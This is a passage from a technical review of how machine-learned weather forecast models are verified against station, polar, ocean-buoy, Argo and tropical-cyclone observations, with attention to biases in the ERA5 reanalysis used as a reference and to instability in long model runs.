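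Station scores for forecasts a few days ahead may also not reflect what users need. The Rockefeller Foundation's *New Report Warns AI Could Close a 70-Year Gap in Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes an exercise in Nigeria in which nearly every action participants would take to prepare for a health threat required weeks of notice. The underlying University of Chicago report identifies forecasts two to four weeks ahead as those that have received the least investment.

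### Places without stations

A station-based score doesn't measure forecast accuracy for people who live far from a station. If 100 stations were spread evenly over Africa, each would represent 300,000 km², about the area of Italy. The 458 Indian stations each represent about 7,200 km² on average. The Trans-African Hydro-Meteorological Observatory has installed nearly 800 stations, but Ligawa and Kaburia note in *Weather Monitoring* that coverage is uneven and large gaps remain.

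The missing places are unlikely to resemble the towns and roadsides where most African stations stand. Observations also improve the analysis nearby, so forecasts near a station probably start from a better state. Suppose 20% of a country's people live near stations, where the forecast error is 1.5 K, and the error elsewhere is 2.5 K. The station score is 1.5 K, but the RMSE for the population as a whole is

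$$\sqrt{0.2\times1.5^2+0.8\times2.5^2}\approx2.3\ \text{K}.$$

Averaging over stations also gives the most weight to the countries with the most stations. If 60 of 100 African stations were in Kenya, a score labelled "Africa" would mainly reflect forecast skill in Kenya. Researchers can reduce this problem by averaging within each country or climate zone first, if each has at least a few stations.

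Gaps in time can also bias the score. If a station loses power in a storm, the score omits forecast errors there during the outage. It also omits morning errors at stations that send no morning report. The average then gives too much weight to ordinary weather and to the hours when stations report.

Satellite products cover areas without gauges, but scores against them are hard to verify there. Nath and colleagues found steady gains of about 3–5% over the IFS in the Congo Basin when they scored forecasts against IMERG, a satellite product. The basin has too few gauges to confirm that forecasts improved by that amount.

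## Comparisons with polar stations, and model behaviour near the poles

At four Antarctic stations, GraphCast's wind forecasts stayed close to ERA5, but ERA5 was far from the measured winds. Much the same happens in northern Norway, where observations are far more plentiful, so sparse observations cannot be the whole explanation. ERA5 also differs from station measurements because its grid is too coarse to represent some mountains and valleys.

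Some learned models also break down or drift near the poles when they run for weeks or years. Grid geometry and network design explain more of this than poor training data does. Models trained on the same ERA5 data behave very differently near the poles, so poor data alone cannot explain the problem.

### Why polar weather is hard to check and to learn

Antarctica has few weather stations for its size. *Robustness of the Recent Global Atmospheric Reanalyses* (2020) checked wind speeds in six reanalyses against 30 staffed stations and 26 automatic ones on the ice sheet. Spread evenly over the continent, 56 stations would each represent about 250,000 km², roughly the area of the United Kingdom.

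Gilbert et al. (2026) write in *The PolarRES dataset* that sparse observations contribute to faults in models' physics, particularly for complex processes on fine scales. Katabatic winds are an important example. They form when air cools over the ice sheet, becomes denser and drains downhill to the coast, and valleys concentrate the flow. ERA5's 31 km grid cannot resolve a valley 5 km wide, so a station at the valley's mouth can record a gale while the average wind over the grid box is moderate.

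Temperature near the ground is difficult for a different reason. In the polar night the surface loses heat and chills the air just above it, often in a layer only tens of metres deep with warmer air on top. A little more wind mixes the warm air down, and cloud sends heat back to the surface, so a small error in either can change the two-metre temperature by many degrees. *Comparison of cloud and radiation measurements to models over the Southern Ocean* (Rowe, Zou and colleagues, 2025) found errors of this kind in ERA5, using measurements from Escudero Station, on an island off the Antarctic Peninsula. ERA5 underestimated the infrared radiation reaching the surface by 16 W/m², and its errors in sunlight were as large as 50 W/m².

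Garza-Girón and Tulaczyk (2024) found significant temperature biases in ERA5 in Antarctica's McMurdo Dry Valleys. Bromwich, Ensign and colleagues found false temperature trends in ERA5 over most of Antarctica before 1979. Most learned models are trained only on data from 1979 onward, but at three low-lying sites the false trends continue to the present. ERA5's winds over the sea around Antarctica, however, follow satellite measurements closely, with larger errors near steep coasts.

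### GraphCast at four Antarctic stations

Guk (2026) compared GraphCast, ERA5 and station measurements in *GraphCast faithfully reproduces ERA5 near-surface wind speed at Antarctic stations*, an abstract for the European Meteorological Society's September 2026 meeting. The comparison uses monthly average wind speeds at four low-lying stations from 2018 to 2020, with 24-hour GraphCast forecasts. It extends work by Rakoczy, Bromwich and Wang (2026), who evaluated ERA5's near-surface winds over Antarctica and how their biases vary by location.

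At all four stations, GraphCast differed little from ERA5, but ERA5 differed substantially from the measurements. At three of them, GraphCast was further from the measurements than ERA5 was. Scoring these forecasts against ERA5 would have made them look good and missed most of their error.

One advantage of monthly averages is that a storm forecast a day late barely changes them, so the remaining error is mostly persistent bias. A network can learn a persistent bias in ERA5, whereas GraphCast largely ignored the intermittent Ethiopian fault. But a station in a windy gap also differs from its grid box every month, and the abstract gives no error sizes and does not separate this mismatch from learned bias.

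Guk suggests that GraphCast may amplify ERA5's errors, but the evidence for this is weak. If GraphCast were equally likely to be more or less accurate than ERA5 at each station, it would be less accurate at three or more of the four stations 31% of the time. A day-ahead forecast should also be slightly less accurate than ERA5, which uses observations from the day being forecast. If ERA5's error were 3.0 m/s and GraphCast departed from ERA5 by an independent 1.0 m/s, GraphCast's error would be about 3.2 m/s without any amplification.

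A physics-based forecast for the same stations and months would show whether the extra error is specific to GraphCast. Guk describes the results as preliminary and plans to add stations, years and models.

### Northern Norway

*A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (Chen, Uebbing and colleagues, 2026) provides that control for the Arctic. It compares wind forecasts from GraphCast, NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 and the physics-based HRES with measurements from 12 stations between 68° and 71° N. The forecasts started at 00 UTC throughout 2016–2022 and covered lead times of 6 to 72 hours, which gave about 367,000 matched cases for each model.

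HRES ranked best against the stations but worst against ERA5. The last column below roughly estimates the station error each model would have if its departures from ERA5 were independent of ERA5's own error at the stations, which was 2.71 m/s.

| Model | RMSE against ERA5 | RMSE against stations | Station RMSE expected from independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 1.31 m/s | 2.89 m/s | 3.01 m/s |
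| GraphCast | 1.14 m/s | 2.94 m/s | 2.94 m/s |
| FourCastNet 3 | 1.24 m/s | 2.96 m/s | 2.98 m/s |

GraphCast's error against the stations is what we would expect if its departures from ERA5 were unrelated to ERA5's own errors, so on balance those departures brought it no closer to the measured wind. HRES's error is smaller than the same assumption implies, because some of its departures were corrections to ERA5, even though they were scored as errors when ERA5 was the reference.

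HRES's lead at the 12 stations is small. When Chen and colleagues resampled the stations, HRES's advantage over FourCastNet 3 was significant but its advantage over GraphCast was not. When they resampled blocks of days instead, both advantages were significant. HRES was therefore better at these stations, but it might not beat GraphCast at others.

The setup also favoured the learned models. They started from ERA5, which at 00 UTC includes observations from later hours, and HRES lost detail when its forecasts were averaged from a 9 km grid to one of about 25 km.

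A forecast can add its own bias to ERA5's. ERA5's winds were on average 0.89 m/s too weak at the stations, and GraphCast's were a further 0.37 m/s weaker, for a total bias of −1.26 m/s. Guk suspects this pattern in Antarctica, but HRES has it too, with winds 0.32 m/s weaker than ERA5's. FourCastNet 3's average was within 0.04 m/s of ERA5's. Chen and colleagues scored a single member of its ensemble, which probably kept strong winds that GraphCast smooths away.

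All three models underestimated wind speed by about 5 m/s when a station measured at least 10.8 m/s, and FourCastNet 3 had the smallest error. Selecting cases by measured wind exaggerates this underestimate, because it picks out moments when the station was windier than its surroundings.

Terrain affected errors more than the choice of model did. At Fakken, on a coastal ridge, errors ranged from 4.6 to 5.2 m/s. At Bardufoss, in a sheltered valley, they were below 1.8 m/s. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models predict weak winds there without representing the valley, because they treat the area as rough mountains, which slow the wind.

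A finer grid removes only part of the error. CARRA1, a regional Arctic reanalysis with a 2.5 km grid, had an error of 2.41 m/s at the stations, 11% less than ERA5's. ERA5 can therefore be a poor reference for local wind even in a well-observed region. Part of the gap at Guk's stations would probably remain even if Antarctica had as many stations as Norway.

### Breakdowns and drifts in long runs

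Learned models take their own output as input, so they can run for any length of time, but small errors can build up. Gupta and colleagues found that the original FourCastNet's values became impossibly large after nine or ten days, which is within the range of ordinary forecasts. The problem started over the poles and then spread across the globe.

*Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) tested eight learned models in two-year runs. It defined a blow-up as exponential growth in the highest or lowest value on the globe that took it outside the ERA5 range. The table gives the average number of days before blow-up began, over ten start dates (five for FuXi).

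| Model | Grid | Two-metre temperature | Height of the 500 hPa surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuXi | 0.25° | 3 | 121 |
| FourCastNet | 0.25° | 6 | 9 |
| GraphCast | 0.25° | 305 | 253 |
| AIFS | N320, about 31 km | 338 | 25 |
| SFNO | 0.25° | none in 730 | 706 |
| Aurora | 0.25° | none in 730 | none in 730 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.25° | none in 730 | none in 730 |
| DLESyM | HEALPix, about 1° | none in 730 | none in 730 |

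In AIFS, the 500 hPa height grew without limit at the poles but stayed realistic elsewhere. Lehmann and colleagues also used global averages to measure how well each model kept its seasonal cycle. AIFS and GraphCast could pass that test after they had begun to blow up, because the unrealistic values covered too small an area to affect the average.

A model can also drift without blowing up. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one two-year run of each model, starting in November 2021. GraphCast's Arctic became much too warm and Aurora's too cold in the second year. AIFS warmed strongly over Antarctica late in its run, and Pangu-Weather lost most of its Arctic seasonal cycle.

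Some failures start away from the poles. FourCastNet 3 failed in all 20 of its uncorrected runs from 2021, and the first sign was in the tropics, 16 to 20 km up. Most of these problems, except for the two fastest failures, in FourCastNet and FuXi, appear well after the 10 to 15 days that forecasters use. They are weak evidence about the quality of a three-day forecast for an Antarctic base.

### Grid geometry

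A regular 0.25° grid has 1,440 points in every row of latitude. Neighbouring points in a row are 28 km apart at the equator but about 120 m apart in the last row before the pole. At the pole, all 1,440 points are the same place. A network that processes the grid as a flat image applies the same operations to every row.

FourCastNet has a further problem near the poles. It uses a Fourier transform, which describes a map as a sum of waves and assumes that the map repeats in both directions. This is correct from east to west, but from north to south it makes the North Pole a neighbour of the South Pole. *Spherical Fourier Neural Operators* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2023) replaced the transform with one that uses waves defined on a sphere. The resulting model, SFNO, ran stably for a year, compared with 25 days for a similar flat model. After six months, its temperatures over Antarctica had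 no visible artifacts, while those of a flat model had artifacts that grew towards the pole.

*Towards Stability of Autoregressive Neural Operators* (McCabe, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) describes another source of error, called aliasing. A network's nonlinear steps create ripples too fine for the grid to represent, which appear on it as false, coarser ripples. This error accumulates with every forecast step. The paper's remedies include a map that continues over the pole and down the other side of the globe. Together, the remedies kept surface wind forecasts stable for up to 800% longer, but that figure does not isolate the effect of the map.

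The best evidence that geometry contributes to errors near the poles comes from a simulation. *DIAGNO* (2026) trained several networks on the shallow-water equations, a simplified model of a thin layer of fluid on a rotating sphere. The equations supply the exact answer everywhere, so no observations are missing. Even so, the flat networks, but not the spherical ones, produced artifacts that began at the poles and eventually overwhelmed the prediction.

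Artifacts can also take the shape of a model's internal mesh. The network in *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (Keisler, 2022) processes weather data on a mesh built from an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces. Its long forecasts developed a hexagonal pattern, which did not appear in a simpler version that stayed on the latitude–longitude grid.

Geometry does not fully explain the problems near the poles. Aurora and Pangu-Weather use the 0.25° grid and never blew up. AIFS did, even though its grid avoids the worst crowding by having fewer points in each row towards the poles. *FourCastNeXt* (2024), a version of FourCastNet that needs less compute, uses the same 0.25° grid. In one example, the original had artifacts around the South Pole at day ten and the new version did not. The two versions differ in the size of the image patches, the starting values of the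 network and the training on several forecast steps, among other things, so the example does not show which change helped. *Advancing Parsimonious Deep Learning Weather Prediction using the HEALPix Mesh* (2023) found that SFNO, despite using spherical waves, had larger errors near the poles than a model on a mesh of equal-area cells.

Rotating the grid could separate its effects from those of geography. An artifact that moved with the grid would come from the grid, while one that stayed over Antarctica would more likely come from the data or the local weather. *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (2026) shows that such a test is possible. It describes three models that were trained on a six-faced grid and then run with the grid turned so that the centres of the polar faces lay at 45° latitude. In the two models with a position encoding designed for the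 sphere, humidity errors rose by about half after three hours. One of these two did not rotate the wind components to match the new grid, and thin streaks of rain appeared near the equator. The test examined transfer between grids, not polar breakdowns.

### Area weights and poor data

Errors could start at the poles because an area-weighted loss barely penalises them there. The cap north of 89° N, for example, covers only 0.0076% of the Earth's surface. In a long run, the model then uses the bad values as input when it predicts neighbouring points.

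This mechanism is plausible but largely untested. Lehmann and colleagues retrained small versions of Aurora and SFNO with many design changes, but they do not report changing the area weights. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with extra weight at the poles, and compare when each breaks down.

Poor polar data alone cannot explain the breakdowns. All eight models in the two-year test were trained on ERA5, but only some failed. In the retraining experiments, a small Aurora model was stable when it predicted the next state directly. When it was trained on the same data to predict the change from the current state, as GraphCast and AIFS do, its temperatures blew up after 72 days. The same switch improved SFNO, so the effect depends on the rest of the network.

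Poor data could still affect the slower drifts, but the pattern does not clearly support this. Antarctica has sparser observations than most of the Arctic, so if poor data were the cause, we would expect larger drifts in the south. AIFS's main drift was in the Antarctic, but GraphCast's was in the Arctic, and one run of each model is limited evidence.

Wang and colleagues reduced some of the drifts without retraining or new observations. They used hydrostatic balance, the rule that a warm layer of air is thicker than a cold one. The thickness of a layer between pressures $p_1$ and $p_2$ is

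$$\Delta z=\frac{R_d\,\bar T_v}{g}\,\ln\frac{p_2}{p_1},$$

where $\bar T_v$ is the layer's average temperature, adjusted for moisture, $R_d$ is the gas constant for dry air and $g$ is gravity. At 200 K, the layer between 50 and 100 hPa should be about 4,060 m thick, and each extra kelvin adds 20 m. Learned models usually predict heights and temperatures separately, so the two can disagree.

The correction, called HADRIAN, starts when the disagreement exceeds a threshold set from ERA5, then moves the heights back towards balance at each step. It removed GraphCast's Arctic warming and suppressed the late Antarctic warming in AIFS, but it did not stabilize FuXi. The versions for GraphCast and AIFS also limit other variables, and some of the limits are based on past climate, so part of the improvement may come from keeping the models near normal conditions.

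The balance check is useful in data-sparse regions because it needs no measurements of the weather being forecast. In all 20 uncorrected FourCastNet 3 runs from 2021, the disagreement crossed the threshold at least 58 days before the run failed. But the check can miss a forecast that is balanced and wrong. Pangu-Weather's forecast atmosphere cooled throughout its depth and its heights fell to match, so the check detected nothing.

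These explanations apply to long runs, not to the errors at Guk's stations. Those errors probably come from inaccuracies in ERA5 and the mismatch between a station and a grid box, since ERA5 was already far from the measured wind before GraphCast made any forecast.

### Sea ice

Sea ice strongly affects the air above it. In winter, open seawater stays near −2 °C, while the surface of thick ice can fall below −30 °C. GraphCast's weather state does not include sea ice, and FourCastNet 3 receives neither sea ice nor sea surface temperature. Such models have to infer the ice from the air above it, the location and, in some models, the date.

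A model that relies on the usual sea ice for the season could make errors when the ice changes. Antarctic sea ice expanded for decades, then declined sharply after 2014. FourCastNet, FuXi and SFNO learned from data that end in 2015, and GraphCast and Pangu-Weather from data that end in 2017, so nearly all of their training years come from the period of expansion. If they rely on the usual ice, they would forecast air that is too cold over newly open water. The error should be small in the first days, while the starting temperatures still reflect the real ice edge, and grow with lead time. Comparing errors near the ice edge between years with much ice and years with little would test this. Ideally, the errors would be measured against buoy or ship observations, since ERA5 does not correct air temperature over the sea.

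A model that includes sea ice does not necessarily simulate it realistically. Roach and Polvani (2026) examined physics-based climate models, which do include sea ice, and found that very few reproduced either the ice's long expansion or its decline. Those with trends close to the observed ones typically had the wrong average ice cover, variability and regional pattern.

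## Comparisons with buoys, floats and cyclone records at sea

Satellites measure the wind over most of the ocean every day, but there are few instruments on the water to check those measurements or the forecasts against. Masi and Balestriero found only small differences between learned models' errors over land and over water, but they used ERA5 as the reference for both. Measurements from the Southern Ocean show that ERA5 tracks changes in the weather there well but has persistent errors in wind, humidity and temperature.

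How far a learned model shares these errors is hard to measure because ERA5 assimilates many of the satellite winds that could be used to test for them. The choice of reference matters for tropical cyclones because ERA5 underestimates their peak winds, so a learned model can match ERA5 closely and still produce storms that are too weak.

### Instruments at sea

Wind measurements over the open ocean come mainly from scatterometers, satellite radars that infer the wind from the roughness of the sea surface. Mironov (2026), in *Wind vector retrieval from miniaturized wave-enabled sea-surface drifters*, puts their accuracy at about 1 m/s in speed and 15–20° in direction, with two to four measurements a day at a given place. Calibrating scatterometers requires wind measurements at the surface, which about 400 moored buoys supply. These buoys cover less than 1% of the ocean, mostly near coasts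 and in the tropics. Another 1,500 or so drifting buoys measure water temperature and currents but not wind. The Southern Ocean, the remote Pacific and much of the Indian Ocean have too few sustained wind measurements to calibrate satellites and check their results.

The standard satellite scatterometer products exclude winds below 3 m/s and rain-contaminated readings, and Mironov found few matched cases above 16 m/s. Any score against scatterometers therefore mostly reflects moderate winds in dry weather, and cyclone forecasts have to be checked against separate records.

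Argo floats measure temperature and salinity below the surface, where satellites cannot, but most dive no deeper than 2,000 m and surface only about every ten days. Few instruments reach deeper water or the water under sea ice, which can stop a float from surfacing to send its data.

### ERA5 over the Southern Ocean

A mooring south-west of Tasmania, at 47° S, is an unusually good test of reanalyses because they do not use its data. *The impact of synoptic meteorology on observed surface heat fluxes* (Sreenath, Alinejadtabrizi and colleagues, 2025) compared the ERA5 reanalysis with the mooring's hourly records from 2010 to 2023. ERA5 followed the exchange of heat between sea and air closely, with correlations of 0.90 for heat passed directly to the air and 0.92 for heat carried by evaporation. But ERA5's winds were too weak and its air was too dry.

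These two errors partly cancel. The heat carried by evaporation is proportional to

$$U\,(q_s-q_a),$$

where $U$ is the wind speed, $q_s$ the humidity of air touching the water and $q_a$ the humidity two metres up. The humidity difference averaged 2.0 g/kg in ERA5 and 1.8 g/kg at the mooring, which by itself would make the heat flux about 11% too large. ERA5's weak winds offset some of this, and its average flux was 6.2 W/m², or 9%, too large. A model that corrected only the wind would therefore get a worse score for evaporation, even though its weather was more accurate.

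One mooring cannot represent the whole Southern Ocean. Sreenath and colleagues cite differences of up to 50 W/m² between reanalyses in net heat exchange over large parts of that ocean. The mooring also returned usable data for only 62% of hours, although the gaps were spread almost evenly over the months.

Truong, Huang and colleagues, in *Biases in the thermodynamic structure over the Southern Ocean in ERA5*, compared ERA5 with 2,186 balloon soundings from the region. ERA5 reproduced the general structure of the lower atmosphere well, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because it had already assimilated these soundings. Its humidity profiles still implied significantly fewer cloud layers than the balloons measured, and a disagreement that remains after assimilation is strong evidence of an error.

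ERA5 has a larger error over the sea ice of the Weddell Sea, east of the Antarctic Peninsula. *The Performance of the ERA-Interim and ERA5 Atmospheric Reanalyses* (King, 2022) found that ERA5's air temperatures closely matched buoy measurements on the ice near 0 °C but were 5–10 °C too warm at −40 °C. The wind speed errors were small, and ice on the buoys' wind sensors may explain much of them.

Unlike the intermittent Ethiopian fault, this warm error recurs whenever the air is very cold, so a network could learn it from ERA5 and score better by reproducing it.

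### Triple collocation

Scientists can estimate the error of a dataset without a trusted reference by comparing it with two others. The meteorologist Ad Stoffelen introduced this method, triple collocation, for sea winds in 1998. It needs three measurements of the same quantity at the same place and time. Call them $x$, $y$ and $z$, and write each as the true value $t$ plus an error that averages zero:

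$$x=t+e_x,\qquad y=t+e_y,\qquad z=t+e_z .$$

Subtracting one measurement from another removes the unknown truth, so

$$(x-y)(x-z)=(e_x-e_y)(e_x-e_z)=e_x^2-e_xe_y-e_xe_z+e_ye_z .$$

If the three errors are independent, the last three terms average to zero over many cases. What remains is the error variance of $x$:

$$\overline{(x-y)(x-z)}=\sigma_x^2 .$$

Swapping the letters gives the error variances of $y$ and $z$.

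The method fails when $x$ is a buoy, $y$ is ERA5 and $z$ is a learned model trained on ERA5. Even if the buoy is independent of both, the model and ERA5 share errors, so the term $e_ye_z$ no longer averages to zero. Let $c$ be the covariance of their errors. The three estimates become

$$\hat\sigma_x^2=\sigma_x^2+c,\qquad \hat\sigma_y^2=\sigma_y^2-c,\qquad \hat\sigma_z^2=\sigma_z^2-c .$$

The calculation adds the shared error, $c$, to the buoy's error and subtracts it from the other two errors. In the invented example below, $c$ is 1.0 m²/s².

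| | True error | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| Buoy | 1.00 m/s | 1.41 m/s |
| ERA5 | 1.20 m/s | 0.66 m/s |
| Learned model | 1.30 m/s | 0.83 m/s |

The buoy is the most accurate of the three but appears to be the least. If the model reproduced ERA5 exactly, both would appear to have no error. The estimates still rank ERA5 and the model correctly against each other, because $c$ lowers both error estimates by the same amount. But comparing each with the buoy would give the same ranking.

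Assimilation causes a similar problem. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (2026) tests winds derived from satellite images against balloon soundings and an operational satellite product. It leaves ERA5 out of the triple collocation because ERA5 assimilates both the soundings and the satellite product, which would push ERA5's apparent error towards zero.

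Mironov's study is a real example of triple collocation's independence assumption failing. Mironov, who works for the maker of the drifting buoy being tested, estimated wind from the waves the buoy measured, using a formula fitted to scatterometer winds. Triple collocation of 2,433 matched cases gave errors of about 0.9 m/s for the buoy, 0.71–0.81 m/s for ERA5 and only 0.27 m/s for the scatterometers. Earlier studies had found errors below 0.5 m/s in each wind component for one type of scatterometer and 0.6–0.7 m/s for the other. Mironov treats the 0.27 m/s as a sign that the assumption had failed. The buoy's formula was fitted to scatterometer winds and ERA5 takes them in, so the scatterometers looked too accurate.

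Representativeness error can have the same effect as a shared mistake. If both of the other datasets miss the gusts and small-scale changes that a buoy records, triple collocation counts those variations as the buoy's error. Mironov cites error estimates of 0.9–1.1 m/s for moored buoys, mostly due to this mismatch rather than to the instruments.

The calculation can also miss persistent bias. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods* subtracts each dataset's average before applying the formula, so an instrument's estimated accuracy would not drop if it always read 1 m/s too low. Forecasters would have to measure such a bias separately.

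*Exploitation of error correlation in a large analysis validation* (2021) explains that users must know any correlated errors in advance or have good reason to think them small. It describes work on an earlier ECMWF reanalysis, ERA-40, in which researchers assumed they could ignore correlations with data that ERA-40 had not assimilated. For a learned model, both of the other sources would have to be data that ERA5 had not assimilated, such as a mooring and a satellite. Replacing only the buoy would leave the correlation between ERA5 and the model.

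### Correcting wind forecasts with marine observations

*Observation-driven correction of numerical weather prediction for marine winds* (2025) describes a learned model that adjusts wind forecasts from the American physics-based system GFS, using the latest reports from ships, buoys, tide gauges and coastal stations. The corrections reduced errors at these platforms by 45% one hour ahead and by 13% at 48 hours.

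The benefit shrinks with lead time because a measurement is less useful for predicting the wind two days later. Some of the benefit may come from correcting local mismatches at coastal stations, which would not improve forecasts for the open ocean. The 45% figure may therefore overstate the benefit for a ship far from any instrument.

These results concern a correction to a physics-based forecast, not the errors of global learned models such as GraphCast or AIFS. Researchers could test those models by scoring them, the IFS and ERA5 against the same open-ocean wind measurements. Drifters like Mironov's could supply many of these measurements, but their wind speeds depend on scatterometers, as does ERA5. Sensors that measure wind directly would give a more independent test.

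### Learned ocean models and Argo floats

Learned ocean models forecast temperature, salinity and currents, and their usual training data have much the same weakness as ERA5. One common source, GLORYS12, is an ocean reanalysis with a grid of about 8 km and 50 levels down to 5,728 m. According to *OceanDepths* (2026), a dataset that pairs surface and subsurface measurements, GLORYS12 combines a physics-based ocean model with Argo profiles and satellite measurements of sea level, surface temperature and ice. Below the 2,000 m that most floats reach, the values come mainly from the ocean model, so a network trained on every level would learn from more than 3,700 m of water where few measurements exist.

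Atmospheric data add further errors. *OceanForecastBench* (2025), a benchmark for learned ocean models, combines GLORYS12 with surface winds from ERA5. Mironov cites persistent regional errors of up to about 0.5 m/s in the ERA5 winds, which matter because wind drives currents and mixes the upper ocean. The benchmark also includes measured profiles and data from surface drifters and satellites, so researchers need not rely on reanalysis alone.

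*A data-driven global ocean forecasting model with sub-daily and eddy-resolving resolution* (2025) compares its model's forecasts directly with measurements from Argo floats. It uses an international test set for 2022, in which each forecasting system interpolates its temperature and salinity to the time and place of every float profile. Satellites provide the reference for sea level. Results from physics-based systems are available for the same points and serve as a control, which the GraphCast tests in Africa and Antarctica lacked.

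Argo profiles are a better test of a forecast than of a reanalysis. The GLORYS12 reanalysis assimilates many of the profiles, so its agreement with them is weak evidence of its accuracy elsewhere. A forecast cannot use a profile that a float records after the forecast has started. But its starting state may include an earlier profile from the same float, and floats drift slowly. As with weather stations on land, a score at the floats may therefore understate the error elsewhere.

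*OceanDepths* suggests training on the reanalysis, then either validating against measured profiles or fine-tuning on Argo. The test profiles should come from years outside the training data, because the network may otherwise have already learned from them through GLORYS12.

### The strength of tropical cyclones

The strongest winds of a tropical cyclone blow in a ring around the eye, often only a few tens of kilometres from the centre. ERA5's 31 km grid is too coarse to represent that ring properly. Weather agencies estimate each storm's path, peak wind and central pressure from all available measurements, and the IBTrACS archive collects their estimates.

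Some agencies average peak wind over one minute and others over ten, which gives a lower figure. *TCBench* (Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues, 2026) uses the one-minute winds of the US agencies and divides the learned models' winds by 0.88 to make them comparable. A forecast of 44 m/s then counts as 50 m/s, so the conversion alone can change a storm's apparent error by 6 m/s.

*Climatological benchmarking of AI-generated tropical cyclones* (Weng and Gori, 2025) instead compared Pangu-Weather and Aurora with ERA5, using simulations of roughly 200 storms from 2020 to 2025 in the North Atlantic and western North Pacific. Both models reproduced the storms' paths, forward speed and outer size well. Aurora also came fairly close to ERA5's distribution of intensity, while Pangu-Weather had larger errors for the most intense storms.

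Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* notes that ERA5 tends to underestimate peak intensity. Aurora therefore agrees with ERA5 partly because it shares this error. If a storm's peak wind were 65 m/s and ERA5 had 45 m/s, a model that predicted 46 m/s would appear almost perfect when judged against ERA5, and one that predicted 60 m/s would appear 15 m/s too strong.

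Weng and Gori also tested the storms against a physical rule that needs no observations. In a mature cyclone, above the layer where friction slows the air, the wind and pressure should roughly satisfy gradient wind balance:

$$\frac{V^2}{r}+fV=\frac{1}{\rho}\frac{\partial p}{\partial r}.$$

Here $V$ is the speed of the wind around the centre, $r$ the distance from the centre, $p$ the pressure and $\rho$ the density of the air. The factor $f$ represents the Earth's rotation. At 20° latitude, a wind of 50 m/s requires the pressure to rise outwards by about 0.9 hPa per kilometre at 30 km from the centre, but only about 0.5 hPa per kilometre at 60 km.

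The learned models' storms satisfied this balance less often than ERA5's did, with notable departures near the centre. Their strongest winds were also too far from the centre, especially in extreme storms. The models cannot simply have inherited these faults from ERA5, since they differed from it in both respects. The faults matter for damage estimates because a storm's wind pattern affects its surge and rainfall as well as its wind damage. But balance does not guarantee a good forecast, since a storm that is far too weak can satisfy it perfectly. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2024) found that no version of FourCastNet satisfied the balance, whatever cyclones its training data had left out, and questions whether enforcing it would help with rare storms.

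Forecasts with similar RMSEs can differ in physical structure. For Tropical Storm Meari in 2022, *ExtremePhysBench* found that Pangu-Weather and GraphCast had average RMSEs within 0.4% of each other, but Pangu-Weather scored 38.8 for physical structure and GraphCast 29.3. For Typhoon Shanshan in 2024, Aurora's RMSE was only 2.5% lower than Pangu-Weather's, but Aurora scored 42.5 for structure and Pangu-Weather 27.9.

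*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the choice of reference data affects how accurate a model's cyclone intensities appear. The paper compares learned ensembles with the IFS ensemble on 178 cyclones. The IFS ensemble's winds appeared too strong for storms from 2021 to 2023, when the reference was ERA5. For storms in 2025, the reference was the analysis from which ECMWF's high-resolution forecast starts. The IFS ensemble's average error in peak wind was then below 10%, while the learned models FGN and GenCast produced winds that were too weak.

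The storms and the version of the IFS differed between the two periods, so the change of reference may not explain the whole difference. But Chalumeau and colleagues also compared ERA5 with the ECMWF analysis for the 2025 storms, and ERA5's peak winds were even weaker than those of FGN and GenCast. Both models were trained on ERA5 and then fine-tuned on ECMWF analyses, yet their distributions of wind and pressure remained closer to ERA5's. This suggests that the original training data still influenced them, although the study did not isolate that effect.

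The ECMWF analysis is not a neutral reference either, because it comes from the same physics-based model as the IFS ensemble. IBTrACS does not come from that model, but it records sustained winds, which are not the same quantity as the instantaneous winds on a model grid.

### Cyclone forecasts by ocean basin

The choice of gridded reference matters less for a storm's path, because evaluators can compare forecast positions directly with IBTrACS. Chalumeau and colleagues converted each ensemble's predicted positions into a map of probability density $\hat p_t$. They then scored the density at the observed position $y_t$, averaged over the set of lead times $\mathcal T$:

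$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\log \hat p_t(y_t).$$

In 2025, FGN had an average score of 12.13 and the IFS ensemble 13.06 (lower is better), so FGN typically gave the storm's actual position about 2.5 times as much probability density. FGN scored better on about 90% of the 41 storms. GenCast had a smaller advantage over the IFS ensemble in 2021–2023. It typically gave the actual position about 1.2 times as much probability density and scored better on 68% of 106 storms.

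These scores include only the ensemble members in which a tracking program found the storm. Chalumeau and colleagues also dropped storms that too few members produced, which removed 12 of the 53 storms in 2025. The results therefore show how well the models place the storms they forecast, but not how reliably they forecast that a storm will form.

Google DeepMind has a separate version of FGN for cyclones, trained on IBTrACS as well as gridded weather data. Gomez and colleagues tested it on 2023 storms, and it did well in the North Atlantic. Its CRPS for position five days ahead was about 218 km, compared with 405 km for GEFS, the American physics-based ensemble. Its CRPS for peak wind was lower than that of GEFS at every lead time. For central pressure, its CRPS was lower up to four days ahead and slightly higher at five.

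The comparison used different sets of forecasts for the two systems, with between 1,700 and 2,000 cases matched to the record for DeepMind's model and between 3,000 and 4,000 for GEFS. It excluded forecasts that ended too early or continued after the storm. No model consistently beat a simple average based on past storms at predicting rapid intensification, which Gomez and colleagues define as a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots (15 m/s) in 24 hours.

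Aircraft fly into many Atlantic storms and measure their wind and pressure, so the records there are relatively good. In most other basins, agencies estimate a storm's strength largely from satellite images. Gomez and colleagues warn that IBTrACS is less reliable in the South Indian Ocean. This particularly affects DeepMind's cyclone model, which is partly trained on IBTrACS and scored against it. If the satellite estimates of strong storms in that basin were consistently too low, the model could learn the same error without its score getting worse. Its Atlantic results show that it can learn intensity from good records, but not how accurate it is off Madagascar or Mozambique.

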